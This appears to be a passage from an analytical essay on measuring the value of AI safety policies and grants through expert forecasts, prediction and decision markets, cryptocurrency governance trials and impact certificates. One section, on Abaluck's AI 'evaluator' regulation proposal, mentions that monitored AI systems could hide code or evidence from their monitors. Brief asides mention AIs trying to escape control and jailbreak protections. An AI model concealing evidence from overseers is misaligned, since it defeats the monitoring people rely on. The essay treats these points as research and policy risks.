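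It is unsurprising that the experts' estimates fell. Saeri and colleagues told the experts only that organisations and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. An effort that achieves nothing isn't cost-effective, so the description nearly implied that the risks would fall. They kept it short so that experts would not fix on arbitrary numbers, and they accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. They also cannot tell whether the largest falls were in the risks that are easiest to reduce or in those that started highest and had the most room to fall.

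An earlier exercise asked about specific policies but surveyed far fewer people. In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop for about 20 forecasters and specialists. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the median answers, which came from five or six people per question. One worry that spring was that programs such as Auto-GPT, in which a language model repeatedly prompts itself, might start to improve themselves. Participants put the chance of this at 90% if governments did nothing, and at 67% if governments restricted models' access to their own APIs, the channels through which software sends requests to a model. Participants thought there was only a 7% chance of such a restriction by 2027. On these numbers, a campaign that raised the chance of the restriction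 from 7% to 17% would lower the chance of self-improvement by 2.3 points. Aldred concluded that work on the policy could have a high impact.

Other answers from the workshop make the policy look weaker. Participants gave a 5% chance to API restrictions together with export controls, which would stop Americans from openly releasing powerful models. With both in place, they put the chance of self-improvement at 60%. So in five of every seven worlds with API restrictions, export controls exist too. For the average over all seven to be 67%, the chance in the other two must be about 85%:

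(7 × 67% − 5 × 60%) / 2 ≈ 85%

API restrictions alone would then lower the chance from 90% to about 85%, and most of the 23-point difference would come from worlds that also have export controls. Medians from so few people may not be this consistent with each other. Still, a correct answer to "how likely is U if this policy passes?" will reflect whatever else tends to accompany the policy, which is a form of confounding.

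### Putting a value on grants

Many funding decisions are too small to judge by their effect on extinction risk. Few people could say whether a $100,000 grant lowers that risk by a thousandth of a percentage point or a ten-thousandth. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, tried to avoid this problem by asking only how much more valuable one grant was than another. Six researchers valued nine grants, the largest of which was just over $1.1 million. The grants had been made four years earlier, so the researchers had some idea of the results.

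Most participants first estimated the grants' value in two ways. They compared grants in pairs, and an app turned the comparisons into a value for each grant. They also compared each grant with a reference grant in its category, and compared the reference grants with a year's work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. After seeing both sets of results, they gave a best guess, discussed the grants for an hour and guessed again.

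Sempere was surprised that the two methods often gave ranges that did not overlap, even though the same person had made both estimates and was supposedly 90% confident in each. How a question was asked could therefore change a participant's answer by more than their stated uncertainty allowed.

After the discussion, participants mostly agreed. For example, their final ranges for the value of a grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI all overlapped. But one ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and another from −16 to 54, and ranges that wide overlap with almost anything. Sempere treats the agreement as weak evidence of accuracy, since social pressure could also have produced it, and suggests asking a separate group to value the same grants independently.

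The method is cheap. Sempere puts the total at 20 to 40 hours, or roughly three to five hours per grant, and guesses that between half and two full-time staff could evaluate every grant in the effective altruism movement each year. For weighty decisions, however, Sempere prefers to spell out the path from grant to outcome and estimate each step. A quick example for the Oxford group, known as GovAI, uses these numbers:

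- a 12% chance that someone builds AGI before 2030
- a 30% chance that this happens in Britain, if it happens
- a 90% chance that DeepMind is the builder, if it happens in Britain
- a rise from 50% to 55% in the chance that things then go well, thanks to GovAI

0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 gives a reduction in risk of 0.16 percentage points. Sempere's post gives 0.081, apparently because it also multiplies by the initial 50%. A version that uses ranges instead of single numbers and reflects a changed view of GovAI's effect gives 0.52.

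Writing out the steps lets a reader find such discrepancies and see where the estimate is weakest. People will be able to check whether anyone builds AGI before 2030, and where, but not whether GovAI raised the chance of a good outcome by five percentage points, which is the only step that concerns the grant's effect. Sempere based that number mostly on GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, having taken a senior strategy post at DeepMind, and thought a better estimate might be anywhere from below 0.5% to above 5%.

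### Letting a forecast trigger regulation

Forecasts might also determine when governments act. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) objects to rules that take effect only after an AI system demonstrates a dangerous ability, because a dangerous change that nobody measured may already have happened by then. Abaluck proposes that AI systems forecast the danger instead.

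A government or outside agency would build several of these "evaluators" from different leading models and give them read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier AI company. Each evaluator would independently estimate the probability of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company went ahead as planned. If the probability crossed a threshold, the regulator would order a pause and human auditors would investigate. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period. The evaluators would first have to perform well against human forecasters on more frequent events, such as model releases and minor security incidents. Abaluck accepts that the best models still trail superforecasters, and would supplement them with human forecasts until they catch up.

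Abaluck doesn't set a threshold, but says that a 10% chance of extinction within a year would demand immediate action. The rule for combining risks is also left open, though one suggestion is to use the highest. That could miss much of the total risk, since five independent disasters with a 4% chance each give an 18% chance of at least one.

The evaluators would forecast only the risk if the company carries on. Valuing an intervention also requires knowing how it would change that risk, and Abaluck admits that regulators would want to know this for each possible response. Such forecasts would depend heavily on the details of the response, so Abaluck settles for forecasts that show some action is needed but "do not reveal the right action".

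Abaluck's sample question asks for the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The safeguards it lists are training the model to refuse dangerous requests, checking customers and limiting access. Asking the same question with the safeguards in place would give a second forecast to compare with the first. But a regulator with twenty possible responses would need twenty such forecasts, and could check at most the one for the response it chose against what happened.

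In a related proposal, *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* suggests that funders commit in advance to pay for countermeasures once a trusted forecast reaches 5%, 50% or 75%. Someone who doubts the threat can make that promise at little expected cost. The essay also warns that an organisation could use forecasts as propaganda by asking sympathetic forecasters leading questions. Paired forecasts carry the same risk, since an organisation that wants its own programme to look valuable can choose whom to ask.

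Companies and the AI systems under observation could also lower the evaluators' forecasts by hiding evidence. Abaluck proposes audits, heavy penalties, and keeping companies from learning which models monitor them, but doubts that anyone can entirely prevent models from hiding code. A falling forecast could therefore reflect better concealment rather than greater safety.

### Why announcements mislead

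Even with nothing hidden, a forecast may barely move when a government adopts a valuable safeguard, because forecasters had expected it. Let π be the probability they gave to the intervention beforehand. The averaging rule for indicator questions applies here too:

forecast before = π × P(U | done) + (1 − π) × P(U | not done)

Once the intervention is certain, the forecast becomes P(U | done). If the announcement tells forecasters nothing else, subtraction gives

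fall in forecast = (1 − π) × value

Only the surprise moves the forecast. Investors say that the rest was "already priced in". Take an invented law that lowers the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4%:

| Chance forecasters gave the law | Forecast before it passes | Forecast afterwards | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9% | 4.0% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 4.1% | 4.0% | 0.1 |

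The law is worth one point in every row, but a funder who judged campaigns by the size of the shift would favour unlikely victories over laws that years of work had made almost certain. In the last row, the forecast gradually took in most of the benefit over those years.

The remedy is to divide the shift by 1 − π. Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011), in *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies*, take π from a prediction market. On the afternoon of the 2004 US presidential election, leaked exit polls lowered George W. Bush's chance of winning by about 30 points, and futures on the S&P 500 share index fell by 0.7%. Dividing 0.7 by 0.30 implies that certainty of a Bush defeat would have lowered the index by 2.3%. That evening Bush's chance rose by 65 points and the index by 1.3%, which implies a gain of 2.0% from a Bush victory, close in size to the first estimate.

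Without the prediction market, a researcher would have had to guess π and decide when to start and stop measuring. Snowberg and colleagues tried nine plausible periods with π fixed at 50% and got effects from −1.5% to +2.6%. When they also let π be 30% or 90%, the effects ranged from −7.5% to +12.8%. Because the change in the forecast is divided by 1 − π, a small error in π matters most when forecasters thought the intervention likely. If a forecast falls by 0.1 points, the estimated effect is one point with π at 90% and two points with π at 95%.

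An election night is also an unusually simple case, since most of the news concerns the election. A law on AI may take a year to pass, and in that time companies release new models, accidents happen and researchers publish results. On a public site, the people who forecast may change as well. A standing panel helps with that last problem. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes one that surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public in successive waves, with questions on AI-caused catastrophe. But all the news between two waves still affects the answers.

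Financial markets react faster, though their movements can be just as hard to interpret. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied US government bonds around 30 dates between late 2022 and the end of 2025 when leading companies released major AI models. At some maturities, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. They began to fall before the releases, perhaps because some outsiders had early access. The falls were concentrated around releases when Metaculus forecasters moved their predicted date for general AI closer.

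A safety strategist would want to know whether investors now considered extinction more or less likely. In standard theory, people save less if they expect either extinction or limitless abundance, so both expectations raise yields. A fall in yields could mean that investors now considered extinction or abundance less likely, or expected slower ordinary growth. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations in which expected growth rises, and say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) compared companies' closed models with models whose weights anyone can download, and found that yields again fell for the closed models but rose for the open ones.

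News of a safeguard may even raise a forecast of catastrophe, because governments often act when they have seen something alarming. Suppose forecasters put the risk at 4%, and the government unexpectedly announces emergency inspections that will halve the risk. Forecasters infer that officials know of a serious problem, and decide that the risk without inspections is 10%. Inspections halve that to 5%, so the forecast rises from 4% to 5%. The inspections lower the risk by five percentage points, but the change in the forecast makes them appear to have raised it by one.

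Forecasts from the 2023 workshop illustrate how strong this effect can be. Participants put the chance of US limits on computing power for AI training by 2025 at 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and at 10% otherwise. By Bayes' rule, someone who heard only that the limits had passed should have tripled their odds of such a catastrophe having happened.

### How many forecasters it takes

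Paired forecasts avoid most of these problems because people answer both questions with the same information. They may also need far fewer people. If individual answers have a standard deviation of s, the average of n independent answers has a standard error of s/√n, so

n = (s / standard error)²

Suppose an intervention lowers the forecast by 0.1 percentage points, and a funder wants a standard error half that size, 0.05 points. In an announcement study, people revise their estimates between surveys for many reasons. If the standard deviation of their individual shifts is 5 points, the funder needs (5 / 0.05)² = 10,000 people. In a paired study, whatever makes one person more pessimistic than another affects both of that person's answers, so it largely cancels out. If the standard deviation of the differences is only 0.3 points, the funder needs (0.3 / 0.05)² = 36 people.

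Averaging more forecasts doesn't remove an error that all the forecasters share. If everyone overrates the intervention by b, the typical error of the average is √(b² + s²/n), where s is the spread of individual forecasts and n is the number of forecasters. With b = 0.2 and s = 0.3, it is 0.206 points for 36 people and 0.200 points for 10,000. A larger panel would mostly make the funder more confident in an estimate that is still too high.

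AI could make very large panels cheap. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes interest in using language models in place of experts, who are scarce and expensive and rarely know both AI development and the risk in question. In one attempt to do this for AI-enabled cyber threats, the models were biased towards well-documented settings and inconsistent with each other, and known answers to check them against were lacking. Even a very large panel of experts simulated by one model would probably share most of that model's errors.

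Shared errors are usually invisible, but a randomised trial can expose them, because the researchers create both of the worlds that the forecasters compare. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a trial by the non-profit Active Site, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. All had the internet, and a randomly chosen group also had language models, some of them without their usual biosecurity safeguards. Before the results came out, 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists predicted how many novices in each group would complete the three core tasks:

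| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster in every group expected AI to help, but the trial found no significant difference. Only about nine novices succeeded in total, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but probably not one as large as the overall medians implied. Averaging the forecasts could not have corrected the mistake, because most of the panel erred in the same direction.

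The result changed the forecasters' estimates of the wider danger only slightly. When 65 of them answered again, their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. Their estimates under hypothetical results of a future trial also moved closer together. But by then they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the actual results, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they were right.

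The later panel's starting figure of 0.3% is lower than the earlier biological risk study would suggest. That study's median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on the troubleshooting test, a mark AI had passed by April 2025. The later figure was lower even though its definition also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The panels were different, so the experts may not have contradicted themselves. But a government that had planned for the risk estimate to rise fivefold once AI passed the test would not have seen that rise in the new survey.

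Similar trials could test part of the case for safeguards. Researchers could give novices harmless laboratory tasks that a model treats as forbidden, randomly assign each novice a model with or without jailbreak protection, and ask forecasters to predict each group's success rate. The forecasters would learn whether they overrate the protection, as they overrated AI's help. They would still have to estimate how many such novices would ever try to start an epidemic.

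## The case for markets on the effects of policies

Whoever commissions a panel to compare the risk with and without a safeguard also chooses its members, who usually lose nothing if they are wrong. Robin Hanson's *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000) proposes opening such comparisons to anyone willing to bet on them, under a form of government called futarchy. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, people betting in markets would estimate whether each proposed policy would raise it, and the government would adopt the policies that market estimates clearly favored.

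In *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson recalls wondering in about 1996 where betting markets could have the highest value of information, the concept that FRI later used to rate indicator questions. Hanson concluded that they should estimate specific outcomes given specific decisions. People starting prediction markets often asked Hanson for advice, but this suggestion usually put them off because they wanted to cover the topics that pundits discuss.

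### Voting on goals, betting on means

The argument for futarchy assumes that democracies fail mainly because they do not gather the information people already have, that speculative markets gather it better than any other known institution, and that we can tell afterwards whether a country has done well or badly.

In support of the first, Hanson points out that when public opinion and expert advice differ on subjects such as tariffs and immigration, policy often follows public opinion. Putting the experts in charge would not solve the problem. They might serve their own interests, and Hanson adds in his short manifesto *Futarchy* that they would soon stop being the people who know most. A market has no fixed list of experts, and people who overrate their own knowledge lose money until they stop. Its price is also public and continuously updated, whereas a survey goes out of date.

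Market prices can be accurate even when most traders are biased. Hanson cites research on election markets in which most traders expected their favourite candidate to win. The prices depended heavily on a minority who posted offers for others to accept. These people invested twice as much as other traders and made a sixth as many errors.

As evidence for the second assumption, Hanson reports that betting markets came closer than national polls to the results of US presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons. Markets also beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales six times out of eight. The election comparison is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a poll records how people would vote that day and isn't a forecast of how they will vote later. Hanson also concedes that no study had directly compared markets with academic institutions. An AI safety funder would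 want that comparison most, since the usual alternative to a market on AI risk is a panel of researchers.

Hanson does not claim to have shown that futarchy would work. He takes the attitude of an engineer, who will gladly work on an idea with a 5% chance of success if the payoff would be thirty times the cost.

### One AI law in two markets

Suppose a parliament is considering a law that would require AI companies to have outside auditors test every advanced model before release. The parliament has already defined national welfare, W, as an index between 0 and 1, and a statistical agency will publish the value of W in 2031.

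An exchange accepts $1 from a trader and issues two tickets, one that pays $1 if the law passes and one that pays $1 if it fails. Exactly one will pay, so the exchange takes no risk. Traders can use their pass tickets to buy claims that pay W dollars if the law passes. Pass tickets and these claims are both worthless if the law fails, so traders need to think only about worlds in which it passes. The price of a claim, in pass tickets, is therefore an estimate of the average value of W in those worlds, written E[W | law passes]. A second market works the same way with fail tickets, and its price is an estimate of E[W | law fails].

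Suppose the price is 0.64 in the pass market and 0.60 in the fail market. Ana, a trader, thinks the index would be 0.70 if the law passed. She deposits $1,000 and receives 1,000 pass tickets and 1,000 fail tickets. She spends 640 pass tickets on 1,000 claims and keeps 360.

| What happens | What Ana receives | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| The law passes and W is 0.70 | $360 + $700 = $1,060 | +$60 |
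| The law passes and W is 0.55 | $360 + $550 = $910 | −$90 |
| The law fails | $1,000 from her fail tickets | 0 |

In the last row the exchange has in effect cancelled her bet.

The government needs a rule for deciding when the markets clearly favour a law. Hanson suggests that the gap between the prices should be at least twice the bid-ask spread for two weeks running. The bid-ask spread is the difference between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest price a seller will accept. If the spread is 0.01, the gap must be at least 0.02. Here it is 0.04, so the law passes. Traders in another market could veto it if they expected the law to lower welfare as parliament will define it in a year's time. Someone who spots a mistake in today's definition could therefore profit from pointing it out. To discourage frivolous proposals, Hanson suggests charging a fee of $100,000 and paying the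 proposer ten times that amount if the policy is approved.

Once the law passes, the exchange cancels all bets in the fail market. Anyone who traded there keeps their pass tickets, which pay back the original deposit. The pass market stays open until 2031, and Ana can sell her claims before then if the price rises.

If the agency then announces an index of 0.68, the traders who set the price at 0.64 were slightly too pessimistic. As with paired forecasts, nobody can check the 0.04 gap between the two conditional prices, which is what the government acted on. After a hundred such laws, a statistician could tell only whether the pass prices were accurate on average. Hanson also accepts in *Decision Selection Bias* that a conditional estimate can differ from the effect a decision would cause.

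### Markets on what AI does to the economy

In a newer proposal that would leave government as it is, *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026) ask AI companies, large technology firms and philanthropic donors to fund markets on the economic effects of AI. Students choosing a career, firms deciding whom to hire and governments planning retraining already have to guess which jobs will last. The markets would give them forecasts of employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead. Annual figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which cover about 830 occupations, would settle the contracts.

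Other contracts would cover AI's abilities, such as scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, or whether a machine can pass Steve Wozniak's "coffee test" by making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. If traders expected abilities to improve quickly but jobs to change slowly, the two sets of prices would suggest that businesses will be slow to adopt AI.

Fradkin and colleagues expect such markets to produce better information than surveys. They call a recent FRI survey of economists, AI experts and superforecasters the most comprehensive record of what experts believe about AI's economic effects, but object that the economists had essentially nothing at stake. Few people have a financial reason to work out which industries AI will affect first, or what will happen to wages in each job. Under their plan, sponsors would pay people to post offers to trade, which would make it worthwhile for others to research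 these questions and bet their own money on the answers.

Fradkin and colleagues do not show that money would make the forecasts more accurate, though it would plausibly elicit more effort. The evidence that Karger and colleagues cite favours polls over markets on questions that run for months or years, as many of these contracts would. Tournaments can also reward accuracy. In a comment on the proposal, a Metaculus employee said that the site's tournament on labour automation has $35,000 in prizes and a team of paid professional forecasters. Another commenter, writing as a trader, warned that a few sponsors with similar views could produce a busy market and a price that implies high confidence without adding new information.

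The most useful part of the proposal for AI safety may be its advice on writing contracts. Fradkin and colleagues want outcomes that anyone can verify, figures that will keep being published in the same form, quantities too large for a trader to manipulate, and subjects that people care enough about to trade on. A contract on whether AI will have caused sales of Cheerios to double by 2030 does not qualify, because nobody can observe whether AI caused the increase. For the same reason, they say that their own employment contracts would not isolate the effect of AI, since a recession could also put bookkeepers out of work.

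These contracts are therefore much like indicator questions that traders bet money on. To judge a retraining programme, traders would need two contracts, one with the programme and one without. It is also unclear how much we could learn about extinction from economic contracts. In FRI's studies, forecasters rated a question about AI revenue among the most informative, but the typical participant saw no value in a question about US economic growth.

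### Trials in cryptocurrency organisations

Several cryptocurrency projects have used markets to make real decisions. Many of these projects operate as decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members hold tokens and jointly control a treasury. The members normally vote on decisions or leave them to a committee.

MetaDAO, which runs decision markets for itself and other projects, measures welfare by the price of an organisation's token. According to Solana Compass' *MetaDAO*, anyone can write a proposal, which goes live once people have pledged enough tokens in support. Half of the project's trading pool then moves into a pass market and a fail market, where people trade the token for three days. The average prices over those days determine whether the proposal passes, and trades in the market for the outcome that didn't happen are reversed. According to MetaDAO's documentation,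 these markets have decided 96 proposals for 14 organisations since November 2023.

One of those proposals was to buy $50,000 worth of MetaDAO's tokens from its treasury. In an interview quoted in Solana Compass' *What is Futarchy?*, MetaDAO's founder says the proposer spent $250,000 bidding up the pass price and still lost.

Participation has been uneven. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* counts 1,648 participants in four votes at one project, Sanctum, but notes that some may have been hoping for free tokens. Few people took part at other organisations. Total trading since May 2024 came to $2.26 million.

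These decisions have no control group, and token prices also move for other reasons. Some of the organisations still held their ordinary votes in parallel, which could show whether members and traders choose differently, but not who chooses better.

A token price is convenient because it is available immediately and the members already care about it. In *Futarchy, Today*, a set of slides for the company Butter, Hajjar (2024) argues against using it because too many other things affect the price and traders may just be guessing what other traders will pay. Butter has a commercial interest in this argument because it runs markets on specific measures of success instead, but it also took part in the two trials that tested that alternative.

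The first was at Optimism, which develops a network of linked blockchains. In spring 2025 it gave a list of 22 projects to a market run by Butter and to its usual Grants Council. Each was to choose five projects to receive 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens. The aim was to increase total value locked (TVL), the dollar value of assets users have deposited, over 84 days.

Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 people made 5,898 trades, after the organisers had removed 4,122 suspected bots. Nearly nine in ten were new to Optimism's governance. They bet play money, although Optimism had promised real tokens to the most successful. These were the top choices:

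| Rank | Market, with forecast rise in TVL | Grants Council |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rocket Pool, $59 million | Extra Finance |
| 2 | SuperForm, $48 million | Rocket Pool |
| 3 | Balancer & Beets, $47 million | SuperForm |
| 4 | Avantis, $44 million | Gyroscope |
| 5 | Polynomial, $41.2 million | Reservoir |

The market's choices gained about $32.5 million more than the council's. Most of the difference came from Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of the top five. The market picked the two best performers, but also the worst of all the projects either side chose. Each list had only three projects that the other lacked, so one more point from the council for Balancer & Beets could have changed the result.

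The forecasts were far too high. They totalled $239 million for the five winners, but a participant in the online discussion put the actual gain at about $31 million. Rocket Pool, which the market ranked first, gained nothing. Optimism thinks that people confused deposits in Rocket Pool with deposits of its token elsewhere, a mistake the council may have made too. It also suspects that people exaggerated because they were betting play money and couldn't lose real money, and that some bid up projects to win them grants.

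Forecasts that are all too high by a similar factor can still be used to rank applicants, but a safety funder often has to decide whether a project is worth its cost at all, and an eightfold error matters a great deal to that decision.

The council served as a rough control, but people dispute whether it was a fair one. One member complained that the council had received little more than names on a spreadsheet, had left some of its votes blank, and was a worse control than random selection would have been. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its normal process.

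Optimism's follow-up, *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, examined whether the market's grants had achieved anything. It compared projects just above and just below the cut-off, where the fifth and sixth had almost identical prices. If only luck separated them, a later difference in growth should be due to the grant. The funded projects seemed to grow more, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after controlling for each project's earlier growth.

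The analysis also does not mention that Silo, in sixth place, received the same grant from the Grants Council, as did three of the four projects that the market ranked seventh to tenth. It counts these funded projects as untreated, so near the cut-off it mostly compares funded projects with other funded projects, but the method needs an unfunded group for comparison.

The second trial used real money. The Uniswap Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency exchange, wanted to attract deposits to a new blockchain called Unichain. Under the plan described in *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols* (Geer, 2025), four lending services competed for $100,000, which would go to the one with the highest forecast TVL. Trading ran from 7 to 11 July 2025, and the bets were to settle a month later.

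Morpho won (Uniswap Foundation, *Winner of Unichain growth CFM 1*, 2025). *Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update* (Walsh, 2025) reports $70,000 of trading and an average TVL of $207 million for Morpho over 30 days. The foundation had planned a larger second round, with two grants of $400,000. It also set aside $100,000 in subsidies for participants in the two rounds (Uniswap Foundation, *Lending Protocol Growth Grant distributed via CFMs*).

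This trial had no control, since no committee made a parallel choice, and the markets for the three losers closed without anyone learning whether their forecasts were right. We also can't credit Morpho's deposits to the grant, because Walsh lists a separate commitment of $250,000 to Morpho for lending incentives. Walsh gives Morpho's TVL in September as $141 million, so the result also depends heavily on the month chosen.

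Both trials left out half of Hanson's design, because forecasters estimated how a project would do with a grant but not without one. A project that would have done well anyway could therefore beat one that the grant would have helped much more. For example, in its losing application, *Unichain growth CFM 1*, Euler expected to reach about $230 million with the grant, but it already had $184 million, four-fifths of that total.

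### What should the market measure?

According to Open Philanthropy's notes of a January 2014 conversation, Hanson recommended first testing decision markets on whether companies should keep their chief executives, because the decision is clear and its consequences are visible fairly soon. The cryptocurrency trials had the same advantages. An AI safety law has no token price, and its results can't be read from a dashboard after 84 days, so the case for using futarchy on AI depends on finding something else to measure.

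Hanson would start with gross domestic product (GDP) and let elected representatives add other things people value, such as lifespan, leisure, the environment and happiness. Each future year would count for a few per cent less than the year before. That discount alone has large consequences for AI policy, because at 3% a year, a loss in 2100 counts for about a ninth as much as the same loss today.

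Extinction poses a more basic problem, which Hanson includes among 33 objections to the scheme: nobody can collect a bet if everyone is dead. Traders will therefore think only about worlds in which people survive. Return to the auditing law, and suppose now that it would cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 3% but slow economic growth a little. In worlds where people survive, W averages 0.60 without the law and 0.59 with it. If we count extinction as zero, expected welfare is

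without the law: 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.570

with the law: 0.97 × 0.59 = 0.572

The law is worth having, but the government would reject it because the market prices would be 0.60 without it and 0.59 with it. The government would still reject it even if bets could pay out after extinction, because a gap of 0.002 is far below the threshold of 0.02.

Hanson's answer to the problem of small effects is that traders could approve a general policy of using narrower measures for lesser decisions. A government might, for example, judge a stadium by regional welfare and a defence policy by the chance of winning a war. For AI laws, the narrower measure might be the number of serious AI incidents recorded each year.

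A law that made companies report incidents would raise the count of reported incidents even if it made AI safer, so traders would forecast a rise and the market would reject the law. Hanson recognises the danger that governments will pursue errors in the measure along with real improvements, and would not let markets approve policies that substantially change how welfare is measured. If the measure were based on reported incidents, that rule would exclude reporting requirements and quite possibly compulsory audits, which are among the main things AI safety campaigners ask for.

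Deaths and financial losses are harder to hide than incidents, but someone would have to decide which of them AI had caused, and Fradkin and colleagues would reject a contract that depended on that judgment. Hanson is more tolerant of imprecise measures. For example, if people care about beautiful city centres, several independent commissions could rank them, and the median ranking could go into the welfare measure. Traders can cope with random errors in such rankings, which average out over many bets. But they have no reason to correct an error that always favours the same kind of policy, because they are paid according to the published measure.

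Even a simple financial figure can mislead. A participant in the discussion of Optimism's trial pointed out that total value locked (TVL), measured in dollars, rises when cryptocurrencies gain value or the dollar falls, even if nobody makes a new deposit.

Someone also has to choose the measure. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a handful of people may decide which values a futarchy market serves, even if the members approve the choice in a routine vote. In AI policy, this choice would settle much of the argument in advance. A measure that gave little weight to people not yet born would favour faster development in many cases where a measure that counted them fully would favour delay.

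Decision markets look more promising for narrow choices inside AI safety. A company could use them to choose between tools for monitoring its AI systems and settle the bets by the share of planted attacks that the chosen tool catches over six months. This would resemble the Optimism trial, but with a measure closer to what the company wants. It still would not show how much catching planted attacks lowers the risk of extinction.

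To account for extinction itself, Hanson suggests adding to the welfare measure a later official estimate of how likely destruction had been. A panel in 2040 might conclude that the world had run a 3% risk in the 2030s, and the bets would be settled using a welfare figure that included this estimate. The panel would know things that today's forecasters do not, such as which AI systems had tried to escape control and what had stopped them. But traders would then be betting on the panel's opinion, and they would profit from their own misconceptions if the panel shared them.

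## The case for paying later, once results can be judged

Hanson's panel in 2040 would look back at a policy so that an exchange could settle bets on it. A funder can use hindsight more simply by waiting until work is finished and then paying for what it achieved. Supporters of this practice, called retroactive funding, argue that people judge past work better than they predict future work. In *Impact Markets* (2022), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX), points out that anyone can now see that penicillin worked and flying cars did not.

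Most people need money before they have results, though. To solve this, Paul Christiano proposed certificates of impact, now usually called impact certificates. Anyone who does something good can declare that they own a certificate for it and sell all or part of that certificate. Buyers treat owning the certificate as equivalent to having done the work, so they should pay whatever they would have paid to make the work happen if they had known how it would turn out. For instance, the developers of a malaria vaccine could raise money by selling the certificate to investors. If the vaccine worked, the investors could resell the certificate to a philanthropist who cares about malaria.

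### What the first buyers learned

In 2015 Christiano and Katja Grace planned to spend $10,000 on certificates for finished work, in an experiment called the Impact Purchase. *Impact purchase first round results* (2015) lists eight submissions, and they bought parts of two. They paid $600 for half of Ben Kuhn's blog post on whether donation matching works, and $400 for 3% of the work of organising parties for readers of a Harry Potter fan novel. In *Explaining impact purchases*, Kuhn told readers to count the post as only half as much of a good deed as they had before the sale.

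Hindsight left the buyers with a lot of guessing. They estimated that a full understanding of donation matching would bring in an extra $6,000 a year for the charities they had in mind, that the post supplied a thirtieth of that understanding, and that the benefit would last three years:

$6,000 × 3 / 30 = $600

They used such figures only to compare projects. They did not try to value three of the eight submissions, in two cases because they could not separate the applicant's contribution from other people's.

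Buyers judging the same work in hindsight could also arrive at very different prices. In *Impact purchase round 2*, the organisers paid $1,000 for one-seventieth of the founding of an effective altruism group in Melbourne, which values the whole at $70,000. Going by the figures in *Impact purchase round 3*, they then paid $1,700 for another seventieth, which values the whole at $119,000, while a second buyer, Owen Cotton-Barratt, paid a price that values it at $50,000. Sellers' asking prices may explain part of the gap.

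The impact purchase took a lot of time for small sums. With half the budget left, the organisers dropped an auction designed to reward honest asking prices because it had made everything much more expensive for both sides (*Final round of the impact purchase*, 2015). Christiano and Grace (*Projections vs. Evaluations*, 2015) also accept that many projects cannot start unless a large funder makes a prediction and pays in advance.

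### How a later verdict becomes a price

In Alexander's version, investors make that prediction. A worker sells shares in a planned project to an investor and uses the money to carry it out. If the project succeeds, a final buyer, normally a foundation, buys the shares for whatever it thinks the result was worth. If the project fails, the investor bears the loss.

Suppose a team wants to build a tool for spotting deception by AI systems. An investor thinks there is a 10% chance that a foundation will pay $1 million for the result in ten years, and requires a return of 15% a year. The investor will pay at most

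price = chance of payment × payment / (1 + required return)^years

0.10 × $1,000,000 / 1.15¹⁰ ≈ $25,000

A team can find a backer if it needs $20,000, but not if it needs $50,000. If the foundation could judge the results in two years, the same shares would be worth about $76,000.

Such a price is a forecast of what the foundation will pay, so anyone who wants to learn from it has to know how the foundation decides what to pay. A 40% chance of $250,000 and a 10% chance of $1 million would give the same price. Alexander suggests final buyers could publish a rough scale, such as $500,000 for an insight into AI alignment as important as certain named ones, and $100,000 for a lesser one.

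Foundations gain from paying later only if investors choose projects better than foundations do. In another of Alexander's examples, malaria projects cost $1 million each, the foundation picks a successful one a quarter of the time, and a skilled investor does so half the time. Each success therefore costs an average of $4 million if the foundation chooses and $2 million if the investor does, so both gain from any price in between. The example leaves out delay. An investor who requires a return of 15% a year would need the full $4 million after five years. If judging the results takes longer, the foundation would do better to choose projects itself, although interest on its unspent money would extend the limit by a few years.

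Certificates mainly raise the cost of work that everyone can already see is good. One of Alexander's reviewers mentioned an AI safety researcher whom foundations might value at $10 million a year but who earns an ordinary engineer's six-figure salary. In a market that paid for full impact, the same research could cost more than ten times as much.

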